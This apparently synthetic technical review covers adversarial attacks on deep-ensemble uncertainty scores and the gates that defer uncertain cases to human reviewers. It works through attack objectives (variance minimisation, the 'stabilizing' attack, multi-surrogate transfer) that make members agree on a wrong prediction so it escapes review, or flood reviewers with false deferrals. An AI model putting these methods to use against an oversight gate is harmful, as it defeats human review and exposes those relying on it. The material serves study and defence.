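# Adversarial attacks on ensemble disagreement and uncertainty estimates, and on deferral to humans

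## How a disagreement gate works and what an attacker can change

A disagreement gate is a rule that lets an automated system act on its own prediction when several models agree, and sends the case to a person when they do not. This hand-over is usually called deferral. Models trained separately on the same task tend to agree where the training data determine the answer and to differ where the data leave it open, so their disagreement can serve as a warning. The idea of a classifier that may decline to answer is much older than deep learning. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) traces it to work by Chow in 1957.

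Adversarial attacks are small, deliberate changes to an input that alter a model's output. Most early research on them studied changes that make a prediction wrong. An attack can also suppress the warning when it should go off, or trigger it when nothing is wrong. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a doctor who uses a tumour segmentation's uncertainty to decide whether it needs a closer look. An attacker could waste the doctor's time by raising the uncertainty, or get a bad segmentation past the doctor by lowering it.

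### From five predictions to one decision

An ensemble consists of several separately trained networks. Given an input, such as an image, each network assigns a probability to every possible class. The system averages these probabilities across the networks and predicts the class with the highest average. It then computes an uncertainty score, a single number that should be high when the prediction is likely to be wrong. If the score is above a threshold, the gate sends the case to a person. Otherwise, the system acts on the prediction.

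Suppose five members classify an input that belongs to either class A or class B, and they give A probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.20, 0.85 and 0.10. The mean is 0.60, so the system predicts A. If all five had given A a probability of 0.60, the mean and the prediction would be the same. The score can distinguish the first case, where the members are individually confident but contradict each other, from the second, where they share a mild preference for A.

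The simplest measure of the difference is the variance of the members' probabilities, which is their average squared distance from the mean. The variance is 0.137 for the divided ensemble and zero for the united one.

The other common measure comes from information theory. The entropy of a prediction, H(p) = −Σ p log p with the sum running over the classes, is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when the classes are level. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the maximum for two classes is 0.693. The entropy of the averaged prediction, or predictive entropy, is 0.673 nats in both situations, because it depends only on the mean of 0.60. To tell them apart one also needs the entropy of each member's own prediction. For the divided ensemble these are 0.199, 0.325, 0.500, 0.423 and 0.325, with an average of 0.354. This average is the expected entropy, and what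 remains after subtracting it is the mutual information:

mutual information = H(average prediction) − average of H(each member's prediction)

Here the difference is 0.673 − 0.354 = 0.319 nats, so a gate with a threshold of 0.1 nats defers. For the united ensemble, the difference is zero, so the same gate accepts.

Researchers usually interpret the expected entropy as data uncertainty, the noise or ambiguity that would remain however much the model learned, and the mutual information as model uncertainty, which more training data could reduce. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, derived this split and a parallel one for variances, which suits numerical predictions. The word "disagreement" for the mutual information goes back to Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian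 Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*. To find training examples worth labelling, they looked for inputs on which the model is uncertain overall but each individual setting of its parameters is confident, as in the divided ensemble above. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes the same quantity as the amount by which uncertainty about the label would fall if one knew the right parameters.

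Variance and mutual information often rise and fall together. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, expanded the mutual information as a series and found that its leading term is the variance up to a constant factor. In the example, that term is 0.274, not far from the exact 0.319. The match is looser for numerical predictions. According to *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024), it depends on the members' predictions being close to bell-shaped with a roughly constant spread, and the two measures diverge when the predictions have several peaks or heavy tails.

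The score a gate uses determines which cases reach a person. Smith and Gal give the example of a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7. Its predictive entropy is high but its mutual information is low, because every ensemble member splits its probability between the two digits in much the same way. A gate that uses only disagreement accepts this digit, and may be wrong almost half the time on digits like it. A gate that uses predictive entropy defers it, but cannot distinguish it from an input on which the members disagree.

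Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the mathematics of the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty but dispute its usual interpretation. If members' probabilities for A spread evenly between 0 and 1, a common way to represent complete ignorance, the mutual information is only about 0.19 nats. If half the members are certain of A and half are certain of B, it is 0.69 nats, so complete ignorance scores well below confident disagreement. They add that ensembles of five to ten members sample the range of possible models very coarsely, which harms the estimate of model uncertainty in particular. The objection has held up. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention rather than a property of the data, and review several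 rival measures without declaring a winner. A gate can still work despite an imperfect interpretation if the score ranks likely errors above likely successes, but the low score for vague, scattered members is a practical weakness that an attacker can exploit.

### Why ensembles became the usual source of the score

Before 2016, the main way to estimate a neural network's uncertainty was to put a probability distribution over its weights and average over it, a Bayesian method that took a lot of computation and was awkward to implement. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed training several ordinary networks on the whole dataset, each with different random starting weights and a different data order, and averaging their outputs. They recommended using five networks. They also tried training each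 network on its own random resample of the data, as is standard for ensembles of decision trees, but this made the results worse.

On ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, the error rate fell from 22.2% for one network to 19.1% for five and 18.7% for ten. The more important tests for a gate used out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in the training data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them letters. The ensemble's predictive entropy on the letters rose as they added members. Monte Carlo dropout, which takes less computation because it randomly switches off parts of a single network, still labelled some letters as digits with high confidence. When they tested both methods on a mixture of digits and letters and kept only the predictions above a chosen confidence level, the ensemble was far less prone to confident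 mistakes than dropout. For the remaining cases, they suggested another solution, such as a human in the loop.

A later explanation came from Fort and colleagues, whom Gillis and Trappenberg credit with showing that networks trained from different random starts reach distinct solutions, separated by regions of poor performance, while the Bayesian approximations that take less compute explore only the area around one solution. Ensemble members that have found different solutions can disagree on inputs that the training data did not cover.

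Ten years later, Gillis and Trappenberg still describe deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard, with reservations. Five networks need five times as much compute as one. The advantage shrinks once the individual members are calibrated, so that their confidence matches their accuracy, and some researchers recover much of the benefit with less compute. In very large models, implicit sharing of weights can make nominally separate members behave like far fewer models. These reservations do not concern attackers, and neither did the 2016 experiment, which used unfamiliar letters that nobody had altered to make the members agree.

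### Coverage and selective risk

Two measures describe a gate's performance: coverage, the share of cases it accepts, and selective risk, the error rate among those accepted cases. Suppose a gate accepts 800 cases out of 1,000 and the system gets 8 of the 800 wrong. Coverage is then 80% and selective risk is 1%. A stricter threshold usually lowers both. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve, and the area under it summarises the quality of the score in one figure.

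Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how much a gate can reduce errors on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes. They used a single network and took its highest class probability as the measure of confidence. Their procedure searches for the threshold that keeps selective risk under a chosen target with 99.9% probability. Without the gate, the network was wrong about 6.5% of the time.

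| Target for selective risk | Coverage on test images | Measured selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% |
| 3% | 89.7% | 2.61% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% |

The system cut its error rate to a seventh of its original level by sending about a fifth of the images elsewhere. This way of setting a gate fixes the risk and maximises coverage. An operator can instead fix the coverage and minimise the risk, for instance because reviewers can handle only so many cases a day. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) sets out both versions. If an attacker inflates the uncertainty scores, a fixed threshold overloads the reviewers, while loosening the threshold to hold coverage steady lets more errors through.

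The 99.9% guarantee depends on future cases coming from the same distribution as the labelled cases used to set the threshold. An attacker who chooses or alters inputs breaks that assumption. The possible damage depends on how much the attacker can change the confidence ranking. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) plots the worst case for an ImageNet classifier, in which every wrong prediction is ranked as more confident than every right one. A user who set the threshold for 22% coverage would then accept only wrong predictions, even though the classifier's overall accuracy would be unchanged.

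### What the attacker can change

The attacks considered here change the input and nothing else. The training data, the members' weights and the threshold stay as they were.

The most common definition of an adversarial example is an input that is close to a genuine one but that the network misclassifies with high confidence. Smith and Gal note that no precise definition exists, and "close" needs a stated measure of distance. For images, this is usually the largest change to any single pixel. The perturbation budget, ε, is the maximum distance the attacker may use. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.005 lets each value change by slightly more than one step on the 256-level scale of an ordinary image file, which a person would not notice.

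Within that budget the attacker looks for the most damaging change, and the standard tool is projected gradient descent. It uses the loss L, the quantity that training makes small and that is large when the prediction is wrong. The gradient ∇L gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. In the form that Ledda and colleagues use, with x for the current input, y for the correct label and α for the step size, one step is

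x(next) = Proj[ x + α · sign(∇L(x, y)) ]

The attacker changes every pixel slightly in the harmful direction. Proj then moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to within ε. The attacker repeats both operations, often many times.

An attacker can replace the classification loss L with the uncertainty score, because averages, variances and entropies all have gradients, and then use the gradient to change the input so that the score falls or rises. Ledda and colleagues write both attacks as the single problem of finding the change δ, smaller than ε, that minimises γ · U(x + δ), where U is the uncertainty score. Setting γ to 1 lowers the score and setting it to −1 raises it.

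How well an attacker can follow the gradient depends on their access to the system. A white-box attacker knows every member's parameters and can compute the gradient exactly. A black-box attacker doesn't know the parameters. In Galil and El-Yaniv's setting, such an attacker can only query the target system for its predicted labels, and computes the gradient on other networks trained for the same task. White-box access is the right test for a defence whose owner cannot be sure of keeping the model secret.

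### Three goals for an attacker

An overconfidence attack lowers the uncertainty score. It does the most harm when the prediction is already wrong and the gate would have deferred it. In the five-member example with the threshold at 0.1 nats, if the true class is B, the system's prediction of A is wrong, but the gate defers it because the mutual information is 0.319 nats. An attacker then alters the input so that the members give A the probabilities 0.70, 0.65, 0.45, 0.65 and 0.40. Each member still favors the same class as before, and the system still predicts A because the mean has only fallen from 0.60 to 0.57. The mutual information, however, has fallen to 0.030 nats, so the gate accepts the wrong prediction. The attack exploits the weakness that Wimmer and colleagues described, since members that are individually unsure produce little mutual information.

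A gate on predictive entropy would have resisted that change, because the entropy rose slightly, to 0.683 nats. To get past such a gate, the attacker has to make the members agree confidently, for instance by moving their probabilities for A to 0.95, 0.92, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.78. Predictive entropy is then 0.386 nats and mutual information 0.020. This takes a stronger attack, since two members' predictions must switch to A, but the ensemble's prediction never changes. It also works against both kinds of gate, because mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, as Smith and Gal observe. Driving the entropy close to zero therefore drives mutual information close to zero too.

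An underconfidence attack raises the score so that the gate defers correct predictions. It does not need to change any prediction either. Galil and El-Yaniv describe it as moving an input towards the decision boundary, where the predicted class would change, without crossing it. Ledda and colleagues class this as a threat to availability, since people lose the system's help even though it makes no extra errors.

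A joint attack makes a correct prediction wrong and also keeps the score low enough to pass the gate. This is harder because the input has to cross the decision boundary. With two classes, predictive entropy is highest exactly on that boundary, where the average prediction is 0.5. If an input starts as a confident, correct A, its entropy has to rise to that maximum and then fall until the ensemble is confident of B. If the budget runs out just past the boundary, the prediction is wrong but the entropy is still near its maximum, so the gate sends the case to a person. Ledda and colleagues describe the same two stages for variance, which grows while the prediction flips and falls only once the new class has overtaken the rest. An overconfidence attack on an existing error doesn't have to pass through this maximum. Galil and El-Yaniv point out that even partial success does damage, because moving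 a single wrong prediction above a single right one already makes the confidence ranking worse. They found that very small budgets were enough to do this.

The overconfidence attack is also limited, because it works only on inputs that the system already gets wrong. On CIFAR-10, the system misclassified about 6.5% of all images. With the 1% target, the gate accepted errors amounting to about 0.7% of all images, so roughly 5.7% were both wrong and deferred. A joint attack could start from the 93.5% that were classified correctly. Even so, if an attacker got all the deferred errors accepted and changed nothing else, selective risk would rise from 0.9% to about 7.7%. That is worse than having no gate, because the correct predictions that the gate had deferred would stay deferred. An attacker who can submit their own inputs can also use out-of-distribution cases that the system was always going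 to get wrong.

The attacker must also know, or guess reasonably well, which predictions are wrong. Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge that this weakens their method for large-scale attacks, and suggest that another accurate model could supply the labels. Some attackers don't need labels. In their example, a company grants loans only where its model is most confident, and someone who wants the company to fail can raise the model's confidence in every approval. Monitoring the model's accuracy would not reveal the attack, since no prediction has changed.

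Only the joint attack can still turn good predictions into accepted errors. Against an ensemble, the attacker also needs one change that misleads most of the members at once, in the same direction, although each of them learned the task separately. If the change moves two members to B and leaves three at A, the members disagree, and the gate is designed to catch that disagreement.

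## Why an attack on one model often works on another

An attacker can often compute a change to an input on one network and use it to mislead other, separately trained networks. Researchers call this transfer. The surrogate is the network the attacker uses to compute the change, and the target is the network the attacker wants to mislead. Black-box attacks on an ensemble depend on transfer, which also gives an attacker who knows only one member's parameters a chance of misleading the rest.

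*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that the share of adversarial examples that transfer ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the surrogate, the target and the data. The size of the change also matters. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested five ImageNet networks (three depths of the ResNet architecture, plus VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) on 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. The size of a change was the root mean square of the differences in pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 255. Changes of 1.2 to 1.6 misled the surrogate every time, but misled the other networks on at most 16% of the photographs. Changes of about 23 misled the others on 61% to 95%. Random noise of similar size misled them on only 14% to 33%, so the direction of the change mattered as well as its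 size.

A budget of 0.005 on the scale from 0 to 1, which a person would not notice, is about 1.3 on the scale from 0 to 255. So in these early experiments, perturbations small enough to be invisible transferred poorly from a single surrogate.

### Shared fragile features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attributed transfer to patterns in the training data. They define a feature as any number that a network can compute from an input, and call it useful if it correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is non-robust if a small change to the input can destroy or reverse that correlation. People recognise a cat by its ears and tail, but faint pixel patterns can also predict the label "cat", and standard training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label. Two networks trained on the same task are likely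 to learn similar non-robust features, so a change that reverses those features' correlation with the label misleads both networks.

To test whether such patterns carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered every training image in CIFAR-10 so that a standard network assigned it to another class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary images. When they chose the new classes at random, the network classified 63.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, they always replaced a given class with the same other class, so the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The network still got 43.7% right, and it could hardly have learned to do this from anything except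 the patterns the attack had added.

They then trained five architectures on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also misled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This is what the explanation predicts, although five architectures is a small sample.

Fragile features don't explain every adversarial example. Nakkiran, cited by Ilyas and colleagues, built examples that mislead the surrogate but don't transfer, and found that a network can't learn to classify normal images from them. Some attacks evidently exploit quirks of a single network. Transfer doesn't always depend on fragile features either. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that training a surrogate to resist small changes made attacks transfer better, up to a point, and suggests that robust features are more universal than fragile ones.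 An attacker who wants to mislead a whole ensemble may therefore do best with a surrogate that is fairly hard to attack.

### Overlapping regions and neighbouring boundaries

If networks share features, the regions in which they go wrong should overlap. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured this overlap by counting the perpendicular directions in which an attack succeeds. Suppose that near the input the loss rises like a straight slope of steepness ‖g‖, that the attacker may move a distance ε, and that the prediction fails once the loss has risen by γ. The steepest direction raises the loss by ε‖g‖. Any other direction works if it achieves at least the fraction α = γ / (ε‖g‖) of that rise, and the largest possible number of perpendicular directions that do so is

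k = 1/α², rounded down, and never more than the number of input values.

For example, if 15% of the steepest rise is enough (α = 0.15), there are 44 such directions. Doubling the budget halves α and quadruples the number of directions, which helps explain why larger changes transfer much better.

Tramèr and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. With two fully connected networks, an average of 44 directions misled the surrogate, and 25 of those also misled the target. A random mixture of the successful directions misled the target 89% of the time. With two convolutional networks, a design better suited to images, an average of 15 directions misled the surrogate and 2 of those also misled the target, but random mixtures misled the target 63% of the time.

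They also measured how far apart two models' decision boundaries lie. For most pairs, the gap between the boundaries was smaller than the distance from the input to either boundary. An attack that goes a little past the surrogate's boundary is therefore likely to cross the target's too. In one test, they trained the target on adversarial examples to make it harder to attack, and the average gap in the attack direction grew from 0.32 to 0.63. The surrogate's boundary was 1.64 away on average, so a change of about 2.27, less than half the budget of 5, was typically enough to cross both.

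Sometimes an attacker doesn't need a surrogate. Tramèr and colleagues attacked models trained to tell 3s from 7s by shifting each digit along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. People could still read the digits, but accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. The weakness comes partly from the task, so ensemble members trained on the same task share it even when their random starts differ.

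Tramèr and colleagues also found a counterexample to the more general claim that any two models which are accurate but easy to attack will share adversarial examples. On the 3s and 7s, attacks transferred between a linear and a quadratic model more than 60% of the time. They then changed two central pixels in each image so that the two values had the same sign in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3, a relation that only the quadratic model can use. Both models remained easy to attack, but attacks on one no longer worked on the other, and an attacker had to combine two separate changes to mislead both. The dataset was artificial, and they left open whether any real one behaves the same way.

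### Aligned gradients and smooth losses

A third explanation looks at the attacker's calculation. The attacker moves the input a distance ε along the surrogate's gradient, since the target's is unknown. If θ is the angle between the two gradients, the target's loss rises by approximately

ε · (size of the target's gradient) · cos θ.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) identifies the size of the target's gradient and its alignment with the surrogate's gradient as factors in transfer. Stronger regularisation, which keeps a model simple by penalising large weights, shrinks the model's gradients and makes it harder to attack. A third factor is how much the surrogate's loss varies around the attack point. On a jagged loss surface, an attacker can end up on a peak that exists only in the surrogate, whereas a smoother surface is more likely to lead to an input that also has a high loss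 on the target.

The ImageNet results fit the alignment part of this account badly. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their five networks were almost perpendicular, with cosines close to zero, yet large untargeted attacks transferred most of the time. When they plotted the networks' decision boundaries around one photograph, the boundaries lined up well. Gradients describe the slope at a single point, and an attack that moves far from that point depends more on where the boundaries lie. A cosine close to zero may also be larger than chance would produce. These networks take about 150,000 input values, and two random directions in a space that large have a cosine of only about 0.003, so a cosine of 0.03 would be ten times the chance level.

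The three accounts are compatible. Similar features give networks similar boundaries, and the gradient determines how easily an attacker working on one network finds a change that also crosses the others' boundaries. None of the accounts reliably predicts whether an attack on a particular input will transfer. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) found that different changes to the same input, all computed against the same surrogate, misled different sets of targets. An attacker who cannot test an attack on the real ensemble doesn't know which members it will mislead, and misleading only some of them triggers the gate.

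### All wrong, or all wrong in the same way

Suppose an ensemble has five members, and an attack made on one of them transfers to each of the other four with probability 0.5. If the transfers are independent, all four succeed with probability 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, so at least one member keeps the right answer in 93.75% of attempts. If the attack always misleads either all four or none, all four transfers succeed with probability 0.5, and at least one member keeps the right answer in only 50% of attempts, even though the transfer rate between any two members is the same. One dissenting member is enough to make a gate with a threshold of 0.1 defer, because the mutual information is 0.50 nats when one of five members dissents and all are certain.

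An attack that misleads every member can still fail, because the members might choose different wrong classes. If five members are each certain of a different wrong class, the mutual information is ln 5, or 1.61 nats, and the gate defers, whereas if they are all certain of the same wrong class, it is zero and the gate accepts. Members can only be wrong in different ways if there are at least three classes. A system that sorts software into malicious and harmless has only one wrong answer for each input, so members that are all wrong must agree.

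In most published transfer rates, any wrong answer counts as a success. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) points out that targeted attacks, which aim for a wrong class chosen in advance, transfer far less often on ImageNet than untargeted ones. Many studies therefore report only untargeted transfer and don't check which wrong class the attacked model predicted, so their rates are an upper limit on how often two networks predict the same wrong class.

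Liu and colleagues attacked VGG-16 without targeting a particular class. When two networks both got an image wrong, they gave the same wrong class in 13% to 40% of cases. Liu and colleagues considered this surprisingly high, since there were 999 wrong classes to choose from. *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2019) describes the chance of a shared wrong label as "not high" and treats it as a reason to use ensembles as a defence. Both descriptions are fair, because shared errors are far more common than chance would produce, and yet a gate that compared two of these networks would still have received different answers in most cases where both were wrong.

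In the same data, untargeted attacks on VGG-16 caused each of the other four networks to give the same wrong class as VGG-16 on 15 to 19 of the 100 photographs. Targeted attacks on VGG-16 made another network give the chosen class on only 1 or 2. An attacker who only needs some error to pass the gate should therefore accept whichever wrong class is easiest to produce.

Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) studied this distinction in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. They counted only images that the surrogate and the target had both classified correctly and on which the attack had misled the surrogate. They recorded whether the target stayed correct, made the same mistake as the surrogate, or made a different one. On three datasets with ten classes each, most of the misled targets made the same mistake. The rate of same mistakes had a correlation above 0.99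 with the overall transfer rate on each dataset.

Models agree on an error more often when there are fewer classes, but the number of classes isn't the only influence. Waseda and colleagues still found a high rate of same mistakes from untargeted attacks on a set of aircraft photographs with 100 classes, and far fewer from targeted attacks.

Some mistakes always differed between networks, even when two networks had the same architecture and starting weights and differed only in the random order of training. In that case, targeted one-step attacks on one dataset produced different mistakes about 20% of the time. With larger changes to the image, networks made the same mistake more often, but made different mistakes no less often. Waseda and colleagues explain this with the fragile features described by Ilyas and colleagues. One altered image can contain patterns typical of a dog and patterns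 typical of a frog, and two networks may rely on them to different degrees.

They tested the idea by building single changes that pushed one network towards one class and a second network towards another. This worked more than 90% of the time on two of the datasets when they knew both networks' parameters. They then relabelled the altered images with either class and trained new networks on them, as Ilyas and colleagues had done. Most of these networks classified ordinary images well above chance, which suggests that the altered images contained patterns of both classes. But a ResNet-18 trained on the labels towards which the attack had pushed VGG-16 reached only 10.2% accuracy, barely better than guessing, so at least some of what misled VGG-16 was apparently useless to the other architecture. The experiment also shows how easily a white-box attacker can create disagreement and so force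 deferrals.

These findings change the earlier illustration. Suppose the attack misleads all four remaining members with probability 0.5 and otherwise misleads none, and each misled member predicts the surrogate's wrong class with probability 0.2. If those predictions are independent, all five members agree on the error with probability 0.5 × 0.2⁴ = 0.0008. If the misled members always predict the same class as each other, the probability is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Real ensembles lie between these extremes, and studies of pairs of networks can't show where.

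The members of a standard deep ensemble share an architecture, which is a reason to expect that an attack on one will often fool the others into the same mistake. Waseda and colleagues found that attacks transferred more often, and caused the same mistake more often, between models from the same architecture family. Liu and colleagues found this pattern less clear on ImageNet, where attacks made on VGG-16 misled the 50-layer ResNet slightly more often than attacks made on the deeper ResNets did. However, pairs of ResNets agreed on the same wrong class more often than other pairs of networks did.

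### Attacking several surrogates at once

An attack tuned to one network makes use of whatever misleads that network, including quirks that no other network shares. If the attacker has to mislead several surrogates with the same change, those quirks help less, and the search favours patterns that all the surrogates use. For a targeted attack with k surrogates, Liu and colleagues minimised

−log [ (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k ],

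where pᵢ is the probability that surrogate i gives to the chosen wrong class. They used four of their five networks as surrogates and tested the result on the fifth, rotating so that each network served once as the unseen target.

| Surrogates | Attacker's goal | Size of change | Success on an unseen network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any wrong class | about 23 | 61–95% |
| 4 | Any wrong class | about 17 | 94–100% |
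| 1 | A chosen wrong class | about 23 | 0–4% |
| 1 | A chosen wrong class | about 31 | 0–5% |
| 4 | A chosen wrong class | about 30 | 11–46% |

With four surrogates, untargeted attacks transferred almost perfectly despite using smaller changes. The improvement in targeted attacks matters more for a gate, because it means an attacker can steer an unseen network to a particular error. Larger changes don't explain this improvement, since enlarging the single-surrogate attack to the same size barely helped.

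Liu and colleagues also sent their images to Clarifai.com, a commercial classification service whose models, training data and labels they did not know. They judged, subjectively, that the service gave irrelevant labels to 57% of the targeted images made with VGG-16 alone and 76% of those made with four surrogate models. The share given labels close to the chosen class was 2% with VGG-16 alone and 18% with the four surrogates.

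Adding a second surrogate can greatly increase how often an attack causes the same mistake in different models. Waseda and colleagues attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, first with a ResNet-18 as the only surrogate and then with a DenseNet-121 added, and tested both attacks on a VGG-16. The number of images on which the VGG-16 made the same mistake as the ResNet-18 rose from 426 to 842, while the number on which they made different mistakes fell from 250 to 216. Because the attack now had to find patterns common to both surrogates, the share of images that misled the ResNet-18 dropped from 92% to 60%. However, more of the successful attacks made the ResNet-18 and VGG-16 agree on the same wrong answer.

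Using several surrogates helps even when the attacker's data differ from the target's. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) developed attacks on ImageNet networks and used them against classifiers trained on other kinds of images, changing no pixel by more than 10 out of 255. Using four surrogates instead of one improved transfer significantly, and in one version reduced a bird-species classifier's accuracy to 29%. All these experiments compare one surrogate with two or four, so they show that more surrogates help but not how quickly the benefit levels off.

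When an attack averages the surrogates' probabilities, it can look nearly finished while still leaving disagreement that a gate would detect. If three surrogates are certain of the chosen class and the fourth gives it zero probability, the average is still 0.75, but one member in four disagrees. Liu and colleagues found that individual surrogates predicted the chosen class on 63% to 99% of the images, and noted that the objective doesn't force every surrogate to do so. Summing the surrogates' separate losses penalises a single disagreeing surrogate much more heavily. Waseda and colleagues used this kind of sum to push two networks in different directions.

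### Where transfer weakens

Members of an ensemble usually learn in the same way from the same labels, and both similarities help the attacker. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) compared networks trained on labelled images with networks trained by other methods, such as reconstructing hidden parts of a picture. Fragile features that were useful under one method were not useful under the others, and adversarial examples hardly transferred between networks trained by different methods. This limits Ilyas and colleagues' explanation, since the features appear to depend on the training method as well as the data. It also suggests that an ensemble whose members were trained by different methods would be harder to mislead with a single change to the input than one whose members were all trained the same way.

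Transfer also depends on how the classes are defined. *The Effect of Class Definitions on the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) examined networks that detect manipulated images. When the target and surrogate used different classes but were otherwise the same, targeted attacks never transferred, and the success of a second type of attack fell by over 40%. An ensemble that averages its members' probabilities can't use this protection directly, because its members need a common set of classes.

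Researchers measured these rates almost entirely on image classifiers, between 2016 and 2023. Language models and vision-language models, which take both text and images, have different training objectives and often produce free text instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. Differences in training objective and in output both reduced transfer among the image networks, so these rates are a poor guide to how often attacks transfer between language models.

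Differences between networks protect less well against an attacker who plans for them. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) observed in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* that ordinary ImageNet networks base their predictions on similar parts of an image, while several defended networks rely on other parts. Standard attacks had transferred poorly to those defences. Dong and colleagues therefore looked for a change that would still work when the image was shifted a few pixels in any direction, which made it less dependent on the exact regions the surrogate used. To avoid the slow process of computing a gradient for every shifted copy, they blurred the gradient of the original image, which they showed gives nearly the same result. Their best attack misled eight defended networks 82% of the time on average, without access to any of them. A defender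 who trains ensemble members to share fewer weaknesses has to test them against attacks like this one that are designed to work despite the differences.

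## Attacks that make an ensemble agree

An attacker who knows every member's parameters can compute the gradient through the whole ensemble and search for a change to the input that moves all the members' predictions in a chosen direction, without relying on transfer. In 2023, Ledda and colleagues compared three objectives: minimising the variance between members, strengthening the class the ensemble already predicts, and pushing the average prediction towards a wrong class. All three can get an error past a disagreement gate, but the members' resulting predictions and the budget required depend on the objective.

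### Minimising the variance

The most direct objective is the variance itself. If pₘ is the probability that member m gives to class A, and p̄ is the average over M members, the attacker minimises

V = (1/M) · Σ (pₘ − p̄)²

The derivative of V with respect to pₘ is 2(pₘ − p̄)/M, so the attack pulls each member's probability towards the average, and pulls hardest on those furthest from it. In the five-member example, the members gave A probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.20, 0.85 and 0.10. The attack pulls the last probability up with a strength of 0.20 and the first down with a strength of 0.14. If the attacker could change the probabilities freely, all five would converge to 0.60. But the attacker can only change pixels, so the probabilities may converge to a different value or not at all.

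In their minimum variance attack, Ledda and colleagues minimised the logarithm of the variance, which worked better than minimising the variance itself. The logarithm doesn't change the sign of any gradient, so the improvement probably comes from numerical precision once the variance is tiny.

Members that meet at 0.60 have stopped disagreeing, but none of them has become confident. In the extreme case, all five give A a probability of 0.5. The predictive entropy is then 0.693 nats, the maximum for two classes. Each member's own entropy is also 0.693 nats, so

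mutual information = 0.693 − 0.693 = 0

The variance is zero as well. A gate that uses disagreement alone accepts this case at any threshold, although the prediction is no better than chance. If five members each spread their probability evenly over ten classes, disagreement is still zero, and the prediction is wrong about nine times in ten. An attacker who can produce such outputs can pass the gate without making any member confident.

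This matters because disagreement is still a common way to measure what an ensemble doesn't know. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) uses the difference between the two entropies as the epistemic uncertainty of a deep ensemble, and calls it "predictive variance". A system whose documentation mentions a variance threshold might therefore use either the actual variance or this difference, and both are low when the members agree on a wrong answer. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026), which proposes a new way to estimate uncertainty from an ensemble, advises treating the method's outputs as supporting signals and not as the only basis for a decision.

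If the system defers cases with high predictive entropy, an attacker can no longer succeed just by making the ensemble members agree, but must also make them confident. The system will also defer more of the ambiguous cases.

### Strengthening the current prediction

The second objective does both. Let p̄(c) be the average probability that the members give to class c. The attacker takes c to be the class that the ensemble already predicts, right or wrong, and minimises

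−log p̄(c)

This reaches its minimum of zero only when every member is certain of c. Ledda and colleagues call it the stabilizing attack.

Suppose again that the true class in the five-member example is B, so the prediction of A is wrong. After a successful stabilizing attack, the members might give A probabilities of 0.97, 0.96, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.97. The average is 0.97, which gives a predictive entropy of 0.1347 nats. The members' own entropies average 0.1340 nats, so mutual information has fallen from 0.319 to about 0.0007 nats. This is far below the threshold of 0.1, and the gate accepts the wrong prediction. An entropy gate with a threshold of 0.3 nats also accepts it.

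The formula contains no term for disagreement, but a high average probability of A limits how much the members can disagree. When that average reaches 0.98, predictive entropy is 0.098 nats. Mutual information can't exceed predictive entropy, whatever the individual members predict, so a gate with a threshold of 0.1 must accept. An average of 0.80 doesn't guarantee acceptance, because four of the five members could be confident in A while the fifth confidently rejects it.

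Ledda and colleagues tested the attacks on CIFAR-10, comparing ensembles of five ResNets with Monte Carlo dropout, which was either trained into the network or added after training. The attacks used 150 steps of projected gradient descent, with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 of the brightness range. On both kinds of dropout, the stabilizing attack reduced variance and predictive entropy more than the other two objectives did, including the one that minimises variance directly. Neither attack reduced accuracy, as one would expect, since they were not designed to change the predicted class.

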